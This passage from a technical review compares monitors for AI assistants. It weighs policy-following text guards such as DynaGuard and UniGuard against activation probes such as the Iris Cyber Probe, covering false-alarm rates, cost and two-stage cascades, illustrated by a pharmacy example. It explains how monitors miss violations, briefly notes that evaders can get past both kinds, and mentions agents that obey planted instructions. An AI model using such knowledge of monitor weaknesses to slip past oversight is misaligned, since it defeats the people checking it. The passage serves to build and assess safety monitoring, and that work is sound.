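The evidence that LPG handles unfamiliar policies better than DynaGuard is weak. LPG's headline accuracy of 84.5% is the average of its scores on GuardSet-X and DynaBench. Almost all of its lead over DynaGuard-8B comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG had trained on other examples from that collection. On DynaBench, which is harder and for which both models had relevant training, the lead is 0.4 points. On PolicyGuardBench, a set of web-agent records paired with policies that neither model had trained on, LPG had an F1 of 77.9 and DynaGuard-4B had 77.0. LPG's latent tokens seem to help, because the same training without them gave 68.1% on DynaBench instead of 72.2%.

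These results are accuracies, not true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate. If LPG were right 84.5% of the time on both violations and permitted cases, each day the pharmacy would catch 42 of its 50 violations and get about 1,540 false alarms.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a more recent family of classifiers, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their training data included examples in which either the policy or an agent's behaviour had been altered, which should make a model less likely to ignore the policy. The models return an explanation and a list of every rule broken. The four-billion-parameter version was right in 89.3% of cases on a benchmark called AdaptiveSafety, but in only 71.8% on DynaBench.

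### Training on some policies and testing on others

All these models are trained on many policies in the hope that they learn a general skill of applying rules. Pham and colleagues tested this idea with UniGuard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. They rewrote each of a thousand safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record, to teach the model to judge the same case consistently in any format. None of this training data contained a written policy. They then trained another version that also learned from the policies in PolicyGuardBench's training set.

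| Guard | F1 on PolicyGuardBench | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| UniGuard, no written policies in training | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard, with PolicyGuardBench's training policies | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, developed with PolicyGuardBench | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The extra policies raised F1 by 5.5 points on the benchmark they came from, by 0.4 on DynaBench, and by 0.1 on ATBench, which tests the safety of AI agents. These results come from one small model and one set of added policies, so training on a wider range might transfer better. Still, the two specialised guards show a similar pattern, since each does much better relative to the other on its own benchmark.

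The scores in the DynaBench column also vary surprisingly little. A tiny model that never trained on a written policy comes within two points of GPT-5.2. It seems more likely that a model can earn most of its DynaBench score by spotting general signs of misconduct, without using the rule, than that UniGuard is very good at applying rules. Sadhu and colleagues' word-counting results also suggested this. The pharmacy therefore can't learn much from a guard's DynaBench score about whether that guard would follow an unusual rule.

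The scores also depend on details of the test. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 59.3 for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, while Li and colleagues report 77.0 for the same model and benchmark. Differences in how they formatted the input or read the model's verdict could explain the gap of about 18 points, which is much larger than most differences between competing guards.

Editing the policy may also make a text guard's threshold unsuitable. Pham and colleagues measured how far each model's stated confidence was from its accuracy. For DynaGuard-4B, the average gap was 19 percentage points on DynaBench and 46 on PolicyGuardBench. UniGuard's gaps were 6 and 10 points, because its training penalized misplaced confidence. So a text guard can apply a new rule immediately and still need a fresh set of permitted conversations to set its threshold, as an activation monitor does.

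### The Iris Cyber Probe

The most detailed recent comparison of an activation monitor with text monitors comes from Reflection AI, an AI company. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues compared their recurrent cybersecurity probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, with three general language models that read the text. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion. The text monitors received the company's cybersecurity policy in their prompts and scored each request or action from 0 to 100. The researchers set every monitor's thresholds on the same data, aiming to flag at most 5% or at most 1% of harmless conversations. These are the results for the probe and two of the text monitors, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash:

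| Measure | Iris | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pieces caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| Harmless pieces flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% | 73.3% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 1% setting | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

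Iris's 20-point lead in the first row is for individual pieces of a conversation. For whole conversations, its lead over Kimi K3 shrinks to 1.5 points at the 5% setting. Which measure matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff review the whole conversation, one alarm anywhere in it is enough. If the system has to stop a single harmful reply and let the others through, it needs to find the right piece, and Iris is clearly better at that.

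Iris also flagged more harmless pieces than Kimi K3, which accounts for some of Iris's lead. But most of these false alarms came from conversations that also contained something harmful. Iris flagged 21% of the harmless pieces in such conversations and 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read the flagged pieces from the harmful conversations, many looked harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

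Iris and the text monitors were given the same policy, but only Iris was trained on the more than one million labelled pieces. The language model that labelled those pieces also labelled the test data, so Iris could learn how that model interpreted the policy, including its mistakes. Each text monitor had to interpret the policy itself in a single call. The study didn't fine-tune a text monitor on the same labels. Doing so would show how much of Iris's lead comes from reading activations.

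On other data, the text monitors did better in some respects. On isolated cybersecurity requests, all three ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more accurately than Iris at false-positive rates below 10%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56% at its 5% setting, and the text monitors flagged at most 0.09%. But the text monitors classified each session as a whole, while Iris scored every token and so had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

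Iris has a clearer advantage in delay. A text monitor has to wait for a sentence or reply to read, whereas Iris scores each token as Beam produces it. With 64 simultaneous users, running Iris on an extra processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. When Iris shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds.

Iris's accuracy was still improving as its training set approached a million examples. That is discouraging for a pharmacy that hopes a few hundred will be enough, though a dose rule is much narrower than a cybersecurity policy and may need fewer. According to Alfano and colleagues, one open direction for research is probes that a user could prompt with a new behaviour to detect.

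### When violations are rare

Catching 93% of violations at a false-positive rate of 5% sounds good, but most alarms will be false if violations are rare. The number of false alarms for each true one is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of conversations that contain a violation. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 does. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are violations and the monitor catches 93. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Staff would therefore see about 54 false alarms for every true one, and an alarm would have less than a 2% chance of being right.

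The pharmacy's violations are five times as common, so it would get about 11 false alarms for each true one. That may be tolerable if checking an alarm takes ten seconds, but not if every alarm interrupts a customer.

The formula applies equally to activation monitors and text monitors. At the 1% setting and one violation in 1,000, Iris would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one, and Kimi K3 about 19. A monitor that catches 93% of violations would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% to raise only one false alarm for each true one. Confirming that rate would take about 3,200 independent harmless cases, by the formula Gao used to get 59 cases for a rate of 5%.

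### What activations add when both sides get the same labels

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), made a more even comparison. Claude models generated about 70,000 requests from a written list of permitted and restricted content, and half of the requests sought information about biological weapons. The researchers used the same requests to train linear probes on a large Claude model and to train smaller Claude models as text classifiers.

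The best linear probes did better than a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the monitored model, but worse than one that used 9%. The researchers ranked the classifiers by how many harmful requests they caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters in practice. A probe that averaged over the whole request did worse than even the smallest text classifier. If the result carried over to a pharmacy's 70-billion-parameter assistant, a good probe would perform about as well as a dedicated text classifier with between 1.4 and 6 billion parameters.

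Another design falls halfway between a probe and a separate classifier. It reuses all the model's computation except the last layer, and retrains a copy of that layer to classify text as harmful or not. This did about as well as a text classifier a quarter of the monitored model's size, while using about 4% of the compute needed to run the monitored model. The 4% figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the true figures confidential. Retraining more layers did not clearly improve the results.

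Few other comparisons are this even:

| Comparison | Same policy for both sides? | Same training labels for both sides? | Which side did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Probes beat small text classifiers and lose to larger ones |
| Alfano and colleagues | Yes | No, only the probe trained on them | The probe, mainly at locating harm |
| Kramár and colleagues | Not exactly, since the text monitors followed a general detection prompt | No, only the probe trained on them | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by a little |
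| Gao | No written policy | Yes | Activations helped on two of four tasks |
| Oldfield and colleagues | No written policy | Yes | The original activations, by very little |

Whitening beat DynaGuard, GAVEL beat Llama Guard, and McKenzie and colleagues' probes beat a large judge. These comparisons were also uneven, because only the activation monitors had examples made for the task.

As Gao argues, activations in principle hold no information beyond what is in the text, but in practice no text classifier extracts all of it. Gao therefore measured how much activations add to text classifiers of limited ability. A classifier based on words caught 38% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, and adding activations raised this to 64%. The text classifier for predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter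 language model. Adding activations still raised its detection rate from 61% to 72%.

Adding activations to the text classifier didn't help on the task about agents that might obey a planted instruction. With or without them, the classifier caught 58% of cases at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, and its actual false alarm rate was 20%. The fourth task had too few harmless cases to set a threshold, and its small gain in AUROC could easily have been chance.

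These gains could have two sources. The activations might contain information about how the model reached its answer that nobody could recover from the transcript. Or a large model might simply be a good reader, in which case it could do just as well by rereading the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using monitors that had to detect whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original conversation. Others read activations from the same model as it processed an altered copy, such as one with all the messages pasted into a single message.

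The monitors with the original activations did best with all four models, but they never beat the best alternative by more than 0.014 AUROC, so the second explanation seems to account for most of the performance. The lead was often larger when paraphrasing the conversation would have changed whether the hint mattered, which suggests that the original computation does sometimes leave useful information in the activations.

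That trace is probably of little use to the pharmacy because a dose recommendation, unlike a hint's effect on the model's reasoning, is visible in the reply. For a rule like this, the main reason to use activations is that the assistant has already computed them.

### A cheap probe before an expensive reader

If the main advantage of a probe is its cost, it makes sense to run it on everything and send only the suspicious conversations to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues write the average cost as

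$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ is the cost of the language model, and $f$ is the share of harmless conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the language model and passes on 5% of conversations, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, putting a probe first cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Sometimes the pair even did slightly better than the language model alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the probe removed some of the language model's false alarms.

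Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a probe with two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a prompted Gemini model. The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Flash wrongly flagged about 14% of the single-message near-misses, twice as many as the probe, but it missed only 14% of the attacks that built up over several turns, half as many as the probe. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, and a cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. People who try to evade monitoring can get past both kinds of monitor.

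Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put several stages inside the probe itself. Their monitor starts with an ordinary linear score and, if the result is unclear, adds terms that multiply the activation's entries together:

$$s = w_0 + w_1\cdot z + z^\top W_2\, z + \dots$$

where $z$ is the average activation over the prompt. Clear cases stop after the linear part. This did about as well as always computing every term, at little more than the cost of a linear probe. It can reduce the number of conversations that need a language model, but it doesn't read a policy, so a new rule still requires labelled examples.

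For the pharmacy, suppose the probe flags 93% of violations and 5% of permitted conversations. The language model then reads about 544 conversations a day instead of 10,000. If it catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the pharmacy catches 42 violations and gets about 25 false alarms. That is far fewer false alarms than either stage would produce alone, but it assumes that the permitted conversations the probe wrongly flags are no harder than usual for the language model. If most of them come close to violating the policy and the language model flags 30% of them, there will be about 150 false alarms.

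### Changing the rule when there are two stages

The second stage can also show staff which rule the assistant broke. A linear probe gives only a number, or at best a score for each token that shows where to look. Staff shouldn't accept the cited rule without checking it, though, because DynaGuard often kept its verdict after the relevant rule was removed.

Whether a two-stage monitor can follow a policy change depends on the direction of the change. If the pharmacy starts allowing conversations about doses of over-the-counter painkillers, the old probe will still flag the ones about ibuprofen, but the language model will read the new rule and let them through. The pharmacy wastes a little computation but doesn't have to retrain anything.

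Suppose instead that the pharmacy forbids its assistant to recommend herbal supplements. The probe was not trained to detect these recommendations, so most violations will score low and never reach the language model, however well the new rule is written. Until the pharmacy has a new probe, it has to send everything to the language model.

At DynaGuard-8B's speed of 1.3 seconds per case, reading all 10,000 conversations takes about 3.6 hours a day on one processor, which a business of this size can easily afford. LPG would need about two hours. The pharmacy could reasonably go without a probe unless it wants to stop replies mid-sentence. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need about 1,500 processors at DynaGuard-8B's speed, or fewer if each handled many conversations at once. That service has a much stronger reason to run a probe before the language model, and it could train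 the probe on the language model's verdicts from the first days of a new rule.
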